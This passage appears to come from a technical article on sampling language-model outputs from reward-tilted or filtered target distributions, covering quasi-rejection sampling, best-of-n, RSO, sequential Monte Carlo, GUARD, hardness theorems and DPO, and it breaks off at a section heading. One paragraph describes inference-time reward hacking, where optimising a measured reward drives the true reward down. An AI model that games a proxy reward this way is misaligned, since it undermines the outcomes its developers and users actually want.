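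Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, turn this mistake into an adjustable setting. Their method, quasi-rejection sampling, takes texts from any proposal distribution q that can be scored and accepts each with probability

min(1, P(x)/(c q(x)))

The designer chooses the bound c, which the paper calls β (unrelated to the KL coefficient). Accepted texts follow a distribution p_c proportional to min(P(x), c q(x)), so the sampler caps the weight of a text at c q(x) when its ratio P(x)/q(x) exceeds c. A larger c brings p_c closer to p and lowers the acceptance rate. The toy sampler with r_max = 2 is the case where q is the reference model and c = e².

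The total variation distance between p and p_c is at most the probability that p gives to texts over the bound. Cutting weights never increases their sum, so texts within the bound, which keep their weights, have at least as much probability under p_c as under p. Only texts over the bound can lose probability, and they can't lose more than they had. In the toy world, D is the only such text, so the distance is at most 0.29. The actual distance is 0.16.

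The method can also estimate the distance by weighting samples from q by P(x)/q(x). Markov chain samplers have no comparable check. But the estimate is reliable only if the samples from q include the texts that matter to it. D is missing from two in three batches of eight texts drawn from the toy reference model, and the estimated distance for those batches is exactly zero. Eikema and colleagues used a million samples for each estimate on language, which makes this failure less likely but still possible.

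The first test of quasi-rejection sampling used a case where exact rejection sampling is impossible. The target was a Poisson distribution with mean 11 and the proposal was one with mean 10, so the ratio of target to proposal probability grows without limit. The method still got within a total variation distance of 0.0001 of the target while accepting a quarter of the proposals.

They then required GPT-2 to use the word "Wikileaks", which is too rare for exact filtering to be practical. Prompting the model with text about Wikileaks makes the word more common, and the sampler can correct for most of the distortion the prompt introduces. Some prompts worked much better than others, and a model already trained towards the target by distributional policy gradient worked best.

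Another experiment used the same kind of trained proposal to generate biographies of scientists, with the target that half be about women. Of the proposal's samples, 69.0% were about scientists and 27.3% were about women. Accepting one text in ten raised these figures to 99.7% and 44.8%, though the total variation distance from the target was still 0.27. Accepting one in a thousand gave 99.8% and 49.5%.

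Paraphrasing was harder. The proposals came from translating an English sentence into German and back, and the target was GPT-2's distribution filtered for similarity to the original. Even at one acceptance in 100,000, the estimated distances from the target for three test sentences were 0.20, 0.42 and nearly zero. The similarity filter also accepted a paraphrase that changed the company name "Bharti Axa" to "Axa Bharthi". A more exact sampler would not have prevented that error, because the filter is part of the target's definition.

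### Keeping the best of n

Developers more often use best-of-n, which generates n texts from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It uses a fixed number of samples and doesn't need r_max. Let F(x) be the probability that a text from the reference model scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two texts have the same reward, best-of-n returns x with probability F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ.

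In the toy world F is 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, so best-of-2 gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.25, 0.39, 0.2625 and 0.0975. No value of β produces these probabilities, because a tilt multiplies the odds by the same factor for each extra point of reward, whereas best-of-2 multiplies them by 2.6 from A to B, 1.35 from B to C and 1.11 from C to D. Best-of-n depends only on how the rewards rank, so raising D's reward from 3 to 300 would not change these probabilities. It also can't make any text more than n times as likely as before.

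Best-of-2 can still be close to a tilted distribution. The tilted distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference model has a β of about 1.88, and the KL divergence from best-of-2 to it is only 0.025. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) proves more generally that if a method stays within the tilted distribution's KL budget and its average reward is lower by ε, its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε/β. Here ε is 0.046. Best-of-2 still produces D a third less often than this tilted distribution does, so a small KL divergence doesn't rule out a large relative error in the probability of a rare text.

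Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, identify when the match is exact. For continuous rewards, best-of-n multiplies the probability density of a text with reward r by nF(r)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(r) is now the share of texts scoring at most r. Tilting multiplies it by a constant times exp(r/β). The two are equal only if

F(r) = exp((r − b)/(β(n − 1)))

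for every r up to a maximum b. In other words, the amounts by which texts fall short of the maximum must follow an exponential distribution. There is little reason to expect a learned reward to have that shape. When they replaced the continuous outputs with d equally likely ones and kept the matching reward, the divergence shrank roughly as 1/d².

Their theorem assumes that samples never tie, so it doesn't cover pass-or-fail rewards, but best-of-n matches a tilted distribution exactly in that case too. With ties broken at random, best-of-n returns an acceptable text with probability 1 − (1 − Z)ⁿ and preserves the proportions among acceptable texts and among the rest. Tilting by a reward of 1 or 0 also preserves these proportions and changes only the total probability of each group. If C and D are the acceptable texts, best-of-2 returns one of them 36% of the time and equals the tilted distribution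 at a β of about 1.23.

Yang and colleagues showed that, for long texts with graded rewards, the two distributions converge when tokens are independent and each adds its own reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, which is much closer to a real language model. The reward must still be a sum of local scores, which excludes rewards such as the correctness of a proof. Also, n must grow exponentially with length, so a budget of 0.1 per token over 100 tokens again requires 22,000 samples. The result shows only that the divergence per token vanishes, so the divergence for the whole text could keep growing.

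*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) removes the mismatch by picking one of the n texts at random, with probability proportional to exp(r(x)/β). The human chooser selected from a large pool in the same way. As n grows, the distribution of the chosen text approaches the tilted one, and the KL divergence between them falls as 1/n. For the toy world at β = 1, the paper's bound on this divergence is 0.15 for ten samples and 0.016 for a hundred. Smaller values of β need more samples, so at β = 0.1 the bound for a hundred samples is 0.17.

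Sampling closer to the tilted distribution helps only if the measured reward tracks the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking in sampling as the point beyond which the true reward falls while the measured reward and the divergence from the reference model keep rising. Even an exact sampler can pass that point if β is small. Inference-Time Pessimism, a method from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), therefore changes the target. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes its weights as growing linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, which gives extreme scores less influence. The method approximates this target by rejection sampling with a capped ratio, much like the cut-off at c.

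### Training on the accepted texts

Making thousands of attempts at every request is rarely practical, so developers often generate the samples once and train a model on them. Ordinary supervised training on texts from p minimises forward KL to p. Kruszewski and colleagues apply this connection to rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own verified answers. This training follows the same gradient as the forward-KL version of their method, except that the samples come once from the original model instead of continually from the current one.

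Good results require enough accepted texts. Khalifa and colleagues had only a few thousand containing the word "amazing", and their model began to overfit before it used the word reliably.

Training on accepted texts also changes how much weight each prompt gets. If one problem's answers pass half the time and another's pass 1% of the time, equal numbers of attempts give the first problem fifty times as many training examples. The target for each problem is still the filtered distribution, but the problems the model already solves most often get the most weight. Keeping a fixed number of accepted answers per problem would avoid this, but the harder problem would then need fifty times as many attempts as the easier one, on average.

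If the developer keeps the best of n samples instead, supervised training minimises forward KL to the best-of-n distribution. Many papers also call best-of-n selection "rejection sampling". In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) object to this usage and treat selecting the top few samples as the β = 0 case of their algorithm.

Their own method, statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO), uses accepted texts in pairs. They began with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between two answers. Existing comparisons usually involve answers from other models. Liu and colleagues argue that the best data for estimating the optimal model would be pairs drawn from that optimal model, which nobody has. RSO approximates them as follows:

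1. Train a reward model on the existing human comparisons.
2. Generate 64 answers to each prompt with the starting model.
3. Choose eight of them by rejection sampling with β = 0.5, using the highest reward among the remaining candidates as r_max.
4. Pair the eight, let the reward model pick each winner, and train on the pairs.

The accepted answers only approximate the tilted distribution. The proof needs infinitely many candidates, while the algorithm removes each accepted answer from a pool of 64. The candidates also come from a sharpened version of the starting model, with a temperature of 0.7 and only the 40 most likely tokens allowed at each step.

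Liu and colleagues compared RSO with several baselines on summarising Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue, using a 770-million-parameter T5 model. RAFT trains on the best sampled answer, and ReST trains on all answers above a reward threshold. The first two columns give win rates against reference answers, as judged by a larger language model. The last two show how often human raters chose a method's answer as the best of three.

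| Method | Summaries, model judge | Dialogue, model judge | Summaries, raters | Dialogue, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST | 34.4% | 15.6% | – | – |
| RAFT | 53.8% | 25.0% | – | – |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 67.7% | 24.0% | 21% | 15% |
| Same loss, pairs from the starting model | 69.0% | 39.6% | 10% | 22% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% | 48% | 31% |

RSO won every comparison, but rejection sampling explains only part of its lead. In dialogue, the win rate assigned by the judge rose by 15.6 points when the pairs came from the starting model and the reward model labelled them, and by only 1.4 more when rejection sampling selected the answers. RAFT and ReST also used a different loss, so their poor results are weak evidence about the sampling.

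A fairer test on the summaries gave the starting-model version all 64 candidates and ran a knockout tournament among them. This version reached 71.1%, less than a point behind RSO. Human raters found a much larger difference between RSO and pairs from the starting model, but they did not judge the tournament version. Among β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, β = 0.5 gave the highest win rates according to the reward model. Keeping the eight top-scoring answers, which corresponds to β = 0, was therefore not the best choice even by this measure.

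### Correcting a text before it is finished

Rejection sampling wastes computation by finishing texts that are already certain to be rejected. For example, a program with a syntax error on its first line will fail whatever follows. A common remedy is to block forbidden tokens at each step, which guarantees valid output but distorts the distribution.

Suppose a model starts half its texts with X and half with Y, and only 1% of its continuations after X are valid, while all of its continuations after Y are. If we sample whole texts and reject the invalid ones, about 1% of the remaining texts start with X. If we instead block invalid tokens during generation, and every continuation looks acceptable until its last token, half the texts still start with X and are then forced into one of the rare valid endings.

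Chan and colleagues illustrate a similar distortion with GPT-2. They wanted completions that were likely after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two sets of next-token probabilities at each step favoured bland answers such as "a great guy", while multiplying the probabilities of whole texts favoured "Carl Sagan". The whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the probabilities from a prompt that asked for a physicist and author outright, while the stepwise scores had a correlation of 0.09.

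Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distortion during generation. It extends many partial texts, called particles, in parallel and weights each by how well it fits the target so far. It periodically resamples, duplicating particles with large weights and dropping those with small ones. In the X and Y example, a particle that starts with X ends up with a hundredth of the weight of one that starts with Y. As the number of particles grows, the weighted collection converges to the target distribution.

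Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied this to data-science code, database queries, planning goals and molecules. Grammar checks were fast enough to run at every token, while slower checks, such as running partial code on a test case, adjusted the weights less often. With this method, small open models outperformed models more than eight times their size. The method needed a fifth to a tenth as many particles as approaches that apply the constraints only at the end.

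They also asked whether the improvement came from sampling the posterior more accurately. They estimated each method's KL divergence from the target and found that the best-performing methods were the closest to it. This supports the probabilistic account, though the methods also differed in which checks they used and when. Chan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of accuracy. They kept the target fixed and increased the number of particles, which can only affect the approximation, and found that better approximations can improve results, though not that they always do.

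Metropolis–Hastings, the standard Markov chain method, keeps a current text x and repeatedly proposes a replacement x′. If the proposals come from the reference model, it accepts x′ with probability min(1, exp([r(x′) − r(x)]/β)) and otherwise repeats x. This formula doesn't use Z or r_max, so the method works when both are unknown. In the toy world at β = 1, a chain at D accepts a proposed A 5% of the time. The chain eventually reaches the target distribution, but successive samples resemble each other and it is hard to tell when it has run long enough. Chains that propose small edits also move slowly through the space of texts. With similar computation, Eikema and colleagues got much worse samples from such chains than from methods that propose whole new texts.

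### Agentic Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo is most attractive when each attempt is expensive, as when an agent takes dozens of steps in a web shop. Hwang and colleagues built Agentic Monte Carlo for this situation. A separate value model, fine-tuned from an open language model on trial runs, predicts how much reward a run will eventually earn. At each step, a run's weight changes by the factor

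exp(V(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}) + r(s_{t−1})/β)

where s_t is the state at step t, r is the reward for a state and V is the value estimate, which includes the current state's reward. A run gains weight when its prospects turn out better than they looked one step earlier. Suppose three runs start from the same state, have earned nothing so far and now have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At β = 1 their shares of the weight are 24%, 32% and 44%, and resampling copies them in those proportions on average.

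Hwang and colleagues ran tests on online shopping (WebShop), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and crafting items as in Minecraft (TextCraft). For both methods in the table, they used 15 runs and reported the score of the best one.

| Task | Agent's model | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
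| SciWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Agentic Monte Carlo did better in eight of the nine comparisons, and 15 runs generally did as well as a best-of-20. On SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini with Agentic Monte Carlo beat GPT-5.1 with best-of-15, at about 6 cents per task instead of 18. With enough runs, the method also outperformed a model trained by reinforcement learning.

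The gains depend on the value model. When Hwang and colleagues replaced it with a language model that was prompted for value estimates but not trained to give them, the same resampling procedure was about as good as best-of-15 on most tasks. This fits the view that a closer approximation to the posterior helps, since poor weights steer the runs towards the wrong distribution. But a best-of-15 score leaves out the mediocre runs that a faithful sample from the posterior would sometimes include.

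The exception, GPT-5.1 on TextCraft, shows how resampling can hurt. Hwang and colleagues suspect that its runs were short, confident and alike, which gave the value model little variety to learn from, so the sampler dropped some runs that would have succeeded. Best-of-n can't drop runs this way because it finishes every run before judging any.

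## Why an autoregressive model may be unable to equal the target

Rejection sampling and sequential Monte Carlo use extra samples to reach the target. A model that generated texts with the target's probabilities, one token at a time, would need no extra samples. Such a model always exists in principle, because any distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. But computing those probabilities can be much harder than checking a finished text, and for some targets no fast model can compute them.

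### Banning a word

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) considers a filter that rejects every text containing a certain word, such as "malaria". A simple way to satisfy the filter is masking, which blocks the word at each step and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, but this distorts the distribution, as in the earlier example of texts that start with X or Y.

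Suppose a model writes two words. The first is "tropical" or "seasonal", with equal probability. The second is "malaria" or "storms", and the probability of "malaria" is 80% after "tropical" and 10% after "seasonal".

| Text | Reference model | Filtered | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| tropical malaria | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| tropical storms | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| seasonal malaria | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| seasonal storms | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

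Filtering keeps "seasonal storms" 4.5 times as likely as "tropical storms", but masking makes them equally likely. Masking divides a text's original probability by the share of probability still allowed at each step, which here is 0.2 after "tropical" and 0.9 after "seasonal". It therefore increases the probability most for texts where the banned word was most likely to come next.

Kim and colleagues consider a sentence that begins "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of". This opening is rarer in the filtered distribution because it often leads to "malaria", but a masked model writes it as often as before. The distortion can be large even with few texts. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), 17 valid strings are equally likely under the original model, and masking gives one of them a probability of one half.

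### The chance of an acceptable ending

To generate from the filtered distribution directly, a model has to look ahead. Let h(s) be the probability that the reference model, continuing from the partial text s, ends up with an acceptable text. The correct probability for the next token v is then

p(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) h(sv) / h(s)

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves this with Bayes' rule. The numerator is the probability that the next token is v and the finished text is acceptable. The denominator, h(s), is the probability that the finished text is acceptable, counting every possible next token. In the example, h is 0.55 at the start and 0.2 after "tropical", so the first word should be "tropical" with probability 0.5 × 0.2/0.55, or about 0.18. For a tilted distribution, the average of exp(r/β) over all continuations replaces h.

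Masking in effect sets h to 1 for every allowed token. Nie, Meng and colleagues prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) that this is exact only if all the allowed tokens have the same chance of an acceptable ending. They measured the error with Qwen3-8B as the total variation distance between the masked and filtered distributions. The distance was 0.17 to 0.68 for sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings, and 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets, where the two distributions barely overlapped. The bracket task is an extreme case, since the unmasked model had only about a one-in-ten-million chance of writing a valid string.

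A distorted distribution can still be useful. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that masking tokens to enforce an answer's format generally improves the answer, because it moves probability from invalid answers to valid ones. But the paper compares masking only with unconstrained decoding, so exact conditioning might do better still.

Some conditions are easy to impose exactly. If the text must start with certain words, the model can continue from them. Simple filters are also manageable for n-gram models, which look only at the last few words, because a program can compute h by tracking a limited number of states. This method isn't available for a neural language model, where the next token may depend on everything written so far.

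Even conditioning on length can be computationally hard. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) constructs a model that writes random true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula. The model stops if the values satisfy the formula and otherwise writes one more token. The probability of the shorter length is therefore the share of all assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing this probability exactly amounts to counting the formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any.

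### The impossibility theorem

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which such algorithms can check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems can't be solved in polynomial time even though a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time.

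Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, applying a polynomial-time filter to a polynomial-time autoregressive model can produce a distribution that no polynomial-time autoregressive model equals. Here, a polynomial-time model is one that computes the next-token probabilities at each step in polynomial time, as standard language models do.

The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause has at most three terms. For example, one formula requires "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" and also "not x₁ or not x₃". The values true, true, false satisfy both clauses, while false, true, false fail the first. The argument has four steps:

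1. Choose a reference model that can write any formula followed by any assignment of values, right or wrong.
2. Let the filter accept a text only if it has this format and the assignment satisfies the formula. Checking this is quick.
3. Under the filtered distribution, a text can then begin with a given formula only if that formula has a solution.
4. Suppose a fast autoregressive model had this distribution. Anyone could feed it a formula and multiply the probabilities of the formula's tokens. The product would be positive if the formula had a solution and zero if it didn't.

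This would solve 3SAT in polynomial time. Since every problem in NP can be translated into 3SAT, P would equal NP, which contradicts the assumption.

P ≠ NP remains unproved. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how long 3SAT takes, as the blog Computational Complexity discussed. This does not affect the theorem, which assumes only that 3SAT takes more than polynomial time. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but this does not settle P ≠ NP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

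### How far the theorem reaches

The proof depends only on whether a probability is zero, so it doesn't rule out a model that gives unsolvable formulas a tiny positive probability. It is also a worst-case result about one specially built model and filter. For everyday filters, such as one that bans a word, Kim and colleagues know of no autoregressive model that equals the target, but they haven't proved that none exists.

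Ordinary fine-tuning fails for a simpler reason. A language model's last step, the softmax, exponentiates each token's score and divides by the total, so every token's probability is above zero. Fine-tuning only changes the scores, so the model can still produce every text it could produce before, however rarely. Kim and colleagues point out that fine-tuning alone therefore can't guarantee a strict constraint. Masking can produce exact zeros, but the 3SAT argument shows that even models that use it can't match every filtered distribution.

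Tilting doesn't reduce any text's probability to zero, so the softmax doesn't prevent a model from matching the target. The 3SAT argument still applies to exact equality. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and s is the share of the reference model's assignments that solve a given formula, tilting multiplies the formula's probability by (1 − s + s e^(1/β))/Z. Comparing this factor with the one for an unsolvable formula would show whether s is above zero. But when s is tiny and β is moderate, the two factors are almost identical, so a model could come very close to the target without solving any formulas.

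Approximating the target can also be hard. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021), from which Kim and colleagues adapted their theorem, proves that for some easily scored distributions, no autoregressive model whose size grows only polynomially with the length of the text can get all the next-token probabilities right, even to within a constant factor. More training data or computation doesn't remove this limit. The proof needs a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether most such distributions are hard.

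Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, give an example that is hard for typical texts as well as for the worst ones. It uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs. Cryptography depends on such functions. Suppose the reference model writes 2n random bits, and the filter accepts them if the first half equals f(x), where x is the second half. An ordinary program can sample from the filtered distribution by choosing x at random and then computing f(x). A left-to-right model has to write f(x) before x, so it must reverse f.

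Arnon and colleagues prove that, for large n, the forward KL from the target to any efficient model of this kind exceeds log₂ n bits. Otherwise, the model's continuation of the prompt f(x) would invert f with probability at least 1/n, which is too high for a one-way function. For numbers followed by their prime factors, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) puts the total variation distance at 0.99 or more once the numbers are long enough, assuming factoring is hard.

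The required order of writing causes the problem in both examples. A model with a private scratchpad could choose x there, compute f(x), and then write both in the required order. Lin and colleagues show that hidden intermediate text lets autoregressive models overcome their limits. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can do this, though training might not lead them to.

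### Training a proposal and rejecting its failures

Kim and colleagues conclude that a strict guarantee requires some checking at generation time. Sampling from the reference model until a text passes would provide it, but only 2 of 500 samples from Llama-3.1-8B passed for one grammar in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, first trains a model q to approximate the filtered distribution, then samples from q until a text passes.

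Let A be the acceptance rate, the probability that a text from q passes. GUARD's output then has the distribution q_b(x) = q(x) b(x)/A. Every text that the target p can produce passes the filter, so for those texts q(x) = A q_b(x), and

log[p(x)/q(x)] = log[p(x)/q_b(x)] − log A

Averaging both sides over p gives

KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖q_b) − log A

The first term on the right is the error that remains in the output after rejection, and the second reflects how many attempts each accepted text takes. Neither can be negative, so the forward KL of q is an upper bound on each, and training that reduces it lowers that bound. Rejection fully repairs a model when the first term is zero. This is true of the model discussed earlier that omits a required word from half its texts. Its forward KL of 0.69 comes entirely from the second term, so rejecting the failures gives exactly the target, at an average of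 two attempts per text.

Since GUARD needs a low forward KL, Kim and colleagues train q with the distributional policy gradient. Few samples meet the constraint at first, so they warm-start training by prompting the model to meet it and fine-tuning the model on the outputs that do. They then switch to the policy gradient.

In one experiment, Gemma-2B had to include "amazing" in texts of 30 tokens. GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, which reduced the average number of attempts from 435 to 2.4. Training used 800,000 samples, about as many as GUARD saves over 1,850 texts. In the other experiment, a GPT-2 model trained on short stories had to continue a negative opening and finish with a sentence that a classifier judged very positive. Acceptance rose from 0.005 to 0.306. In both experiments, supervised training on filtered samples from the original model stopped improving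 early, while policy-gradient training continued to improve.

Kim and colleagues describe the distortion as minimal, but for the "amazing" constraint the output's KL from the target was still 0.633. This means GUARD gives texts from the target, on a geometric average, only about 53% of their correct probability. GUARD is far better than a crude alternative they tried, which forces "amazing" into the last position if it hasn't already appeared. That sampler always meets the constraint, but its KL was 6.06, about the same as the untrained model's. It puts nearly all the probability on texts with "amazing" added at the end, so texts that use the word earlier are as rare as before.

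*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) uses rejected samples to avoid repeating known failures, while still sampling exactly from the target. On tests that generate inputs for finding software bugs, it lowered the rejection rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, whereas an earlier adaptive method sometimes still rejected more than 99% after 1,000.

### Asking for a result and conditioning on it

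Kim and colleagues also tried using prompting alone as the proposal, with instructions such as "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'", and again rejected the texts that failed. Prompting raised the acceptance rate without training, but it made the accepted texts more alike. Both measures in the table are higher when texts are more alike. Self-BLEU here counts runs of five words or word pieces that the texts share, and semantic similarity compares their meanings.

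| Task | Source of accepted texts | Self-BLEU | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing" | Target | 0.032 | 0.365 |
| | Trained proposal | 0.040 | 0.372 |
| | Prompted proposal | 0.156 | 0.488 |
| Positive ending | Target | 0.337 | 0.876 |
| | Trained proposal | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| | Prompted proposal | 0.554 | 0.956 |

The prompted texts also tended to be generic and to use "amazing" near the beginning, whereas the word appeared fairly evenly throughout the target texts. The prompted stories turned cheerful abruptly and too early. Rejection can't correct these faults, because the texts pass the filter and rejection doesn't change the relative proportions of passing texts in the proposal.

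Prompting conditions the model on a different event than filtering does. The model predicts what would follow the instruction, while the filter selects any text that contains "amazing". If we treat the instruction and the text as one document, Bayes' rule weights each text by how likely the instruction is to precede it. The prompted and filtered distributions therefore match only if the instruction is equally likely before every text that contains "amazing" and never precedes a text without it. Such an instruction probably precedes language exercises and sample sentences. A travel story that happens to say "amazing" in its last line also passes the filter, but it is an unlikely response to the instruction. This explanation fits the generic texts that Kim and colleagues found, but they didn't test it.

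The same distinction applies to requests for correct code. People who ask for correct code often get code with bugs, so a model that accurately predicts what follows such a request should sometimes produce bugs too. Conditioning on the code passing its tests removes every program that fails them. An instruction in the prompt therefore can't replace conditioning on the result unless we check that the two give similar texts.

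Gemma-2B and GPT-2 are small models, used in these experiments as plain text predictors, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a current assistant. Training an assistant to follow instructions makes it more likely to comply, but doesn't by itself make its compliant answers follow the original model's proportions. Prompting is still useful for GUARD's warm start because it quickly supplies texts that pass, and later training moves their proportions towards the target.

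## Direct preference optimization and the closed form

The methods described so far generate texts and score them, either to train a model or to choose among its outputs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on a fixed set of human comparisons, with no separate reward model and no text generation during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to RLHF. The method relies on the formula for the tilted distribution, which can be solved for the reward.

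### The Bradley–Terry model

The formula that developers use to fit reward models to human choices comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In terms of the difference between two rewards, it is

P(x₁ beats x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

In the toy world, D's reward is 1 higher than C's and 3 higher than A's, so raters pick D over C 73% of the time and D over A 95% of the time.

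Developers can estimate these differences only because raters sometimes disagree. If D won 95 of 100 comparisons with A, the estimated difference would be log(95/5), or about 2.94. If D won all 100, the estimate would be infinite.

To train a reward model for RLHF, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(x_w) − r(x_l)), where x_w is the winner of a comparison and x_l the loser. They then run reinforcement learning against the fitted reward. DPO combines the two stages.

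### Solving for the reward

The tilted distribution is p(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β log[p(x)/π_ref(x)] + β log Z

On its own this is not much help, since nobody can compute Z. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z is the same in both, so it cancels:

P(x₁ beats x₂) = σ( β log[p(x₁)/π_ref(x₁)] − β log[p(x₂)/π_ref(x₂)] )

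Z does vary from prompt to prompt, but the two answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown p turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the language model itself:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log[π_θ(x_w)/π_ref(x_w)] − β log[π_θ(x_l)/π_ref(x_l)] ) ]

Computing it takes only the probabilities of two finished texts under two models. The quantity β log[π_θ(x)/π_ref(x)] is the implicit reward. For the four texts at β = 1, the tilted distribution has these implicit rewards:

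| Text | p | p/π_ref | Implicit reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.146 | 0.29 | −1.232 | 0 |
| B | 0.238 | 0.79 | −0.232 | 1 |
| C | 0.323 | 2.16 | 0.768 | 2 |
| D | 0.293 | 5.86 | 1.768 | 3 |

Every implicit reward is below the true reward by β log Z = 1.232, so the differences between rewards are exact. At β = 0.5 the shift is 1.718, and the differences are again exact.

Rafailov and colleagues show that writing rewards this way loses no generality. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt share a tilted distribution, and exactly one function in each such set has the form β log[π(x)/π_ref(x)] for some model π.

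For each comparison, training raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, in proportion to β σ(r̂(x_l) − r̂(x_w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. The update is therefore larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. At the target with β = 1, a win for D over A has a weight of 0.047 and a win for A has a weight of 0.953. Since D wins 95.3% of the time, the small updates from its frequent wins and the large updates from A's rare wins cancel on average, so training does not separate the two texts any further.

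### What the derivation assumes

Minimising the loss yields the tilted distribution under four conditions:

1. Raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model says.
2. The comparisons link all the texts, directly or through other texts.
3. There are enough comparisons to estimate the win rates.
4. The model can represent p.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, confirm that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when the Bradley–Terry model holds and the fit is perfect. The fourth condition is easy to overlook because the closed form appears early in the derivation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the formula solves the problem over every possible policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them.

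The first condition fails if preferences form a cycle. Suppose raters pick B over A, C over B and A over C, each 80% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce these preferences. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three texts the same reward, so DPO leaves their relative probabilities unchanged despite strong preferences in every pair. Ordinary RLHF, which uses a Bradley–Terry reward model, fails in the same way.

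### One comparison among four texts

The second condition is where DPO and RLHF part. Suppose the data consist only of comparisons between D and A, and there are enough of them to show that D wins 95% of the time. Consider a model that gives A a probability of 0.010 and D a probability of 0.020. At β = 1, the difference between the implicit rewards is

log(0.020/0.05) − log(0.010/0.50) = log 0.4 − log 0.02 = log 20 ≈ 3.00

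The model fits the reward difference almost exactly, so its loss is almost at its minimum. Yet the probability of D has fallen from 0.05 to 0.02, even though D is the best text and wins nearly every comparison. B and C together have 97% of the probability. The tilted distribution would have raised D to 0.293.

Any model in which D is about twice as likely as A does equally well on this loss, whether D's probability is close to zero or as high as 0.67. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that the loss controls the ratio within a pair without keeping each text's own probability near π_ref. The penalised objective J does differ between these models. If B and C keep their original proportions, the model above has a J of about 0.67, which is worse than the 0.75 for the unchanged reference model.

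Adding comparisons between B and C wouldn't help, because the total probability of A and D could still change. One further link, such as a comparison between C and D, would determine all four probabilities, since three reward differences and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 are enough. But a real dataset may have a single pair for a prompt with more possible answers than anyone could list. The probabilities of the other answers then depend on how the network generalises from the few texts it was trained on.

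### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

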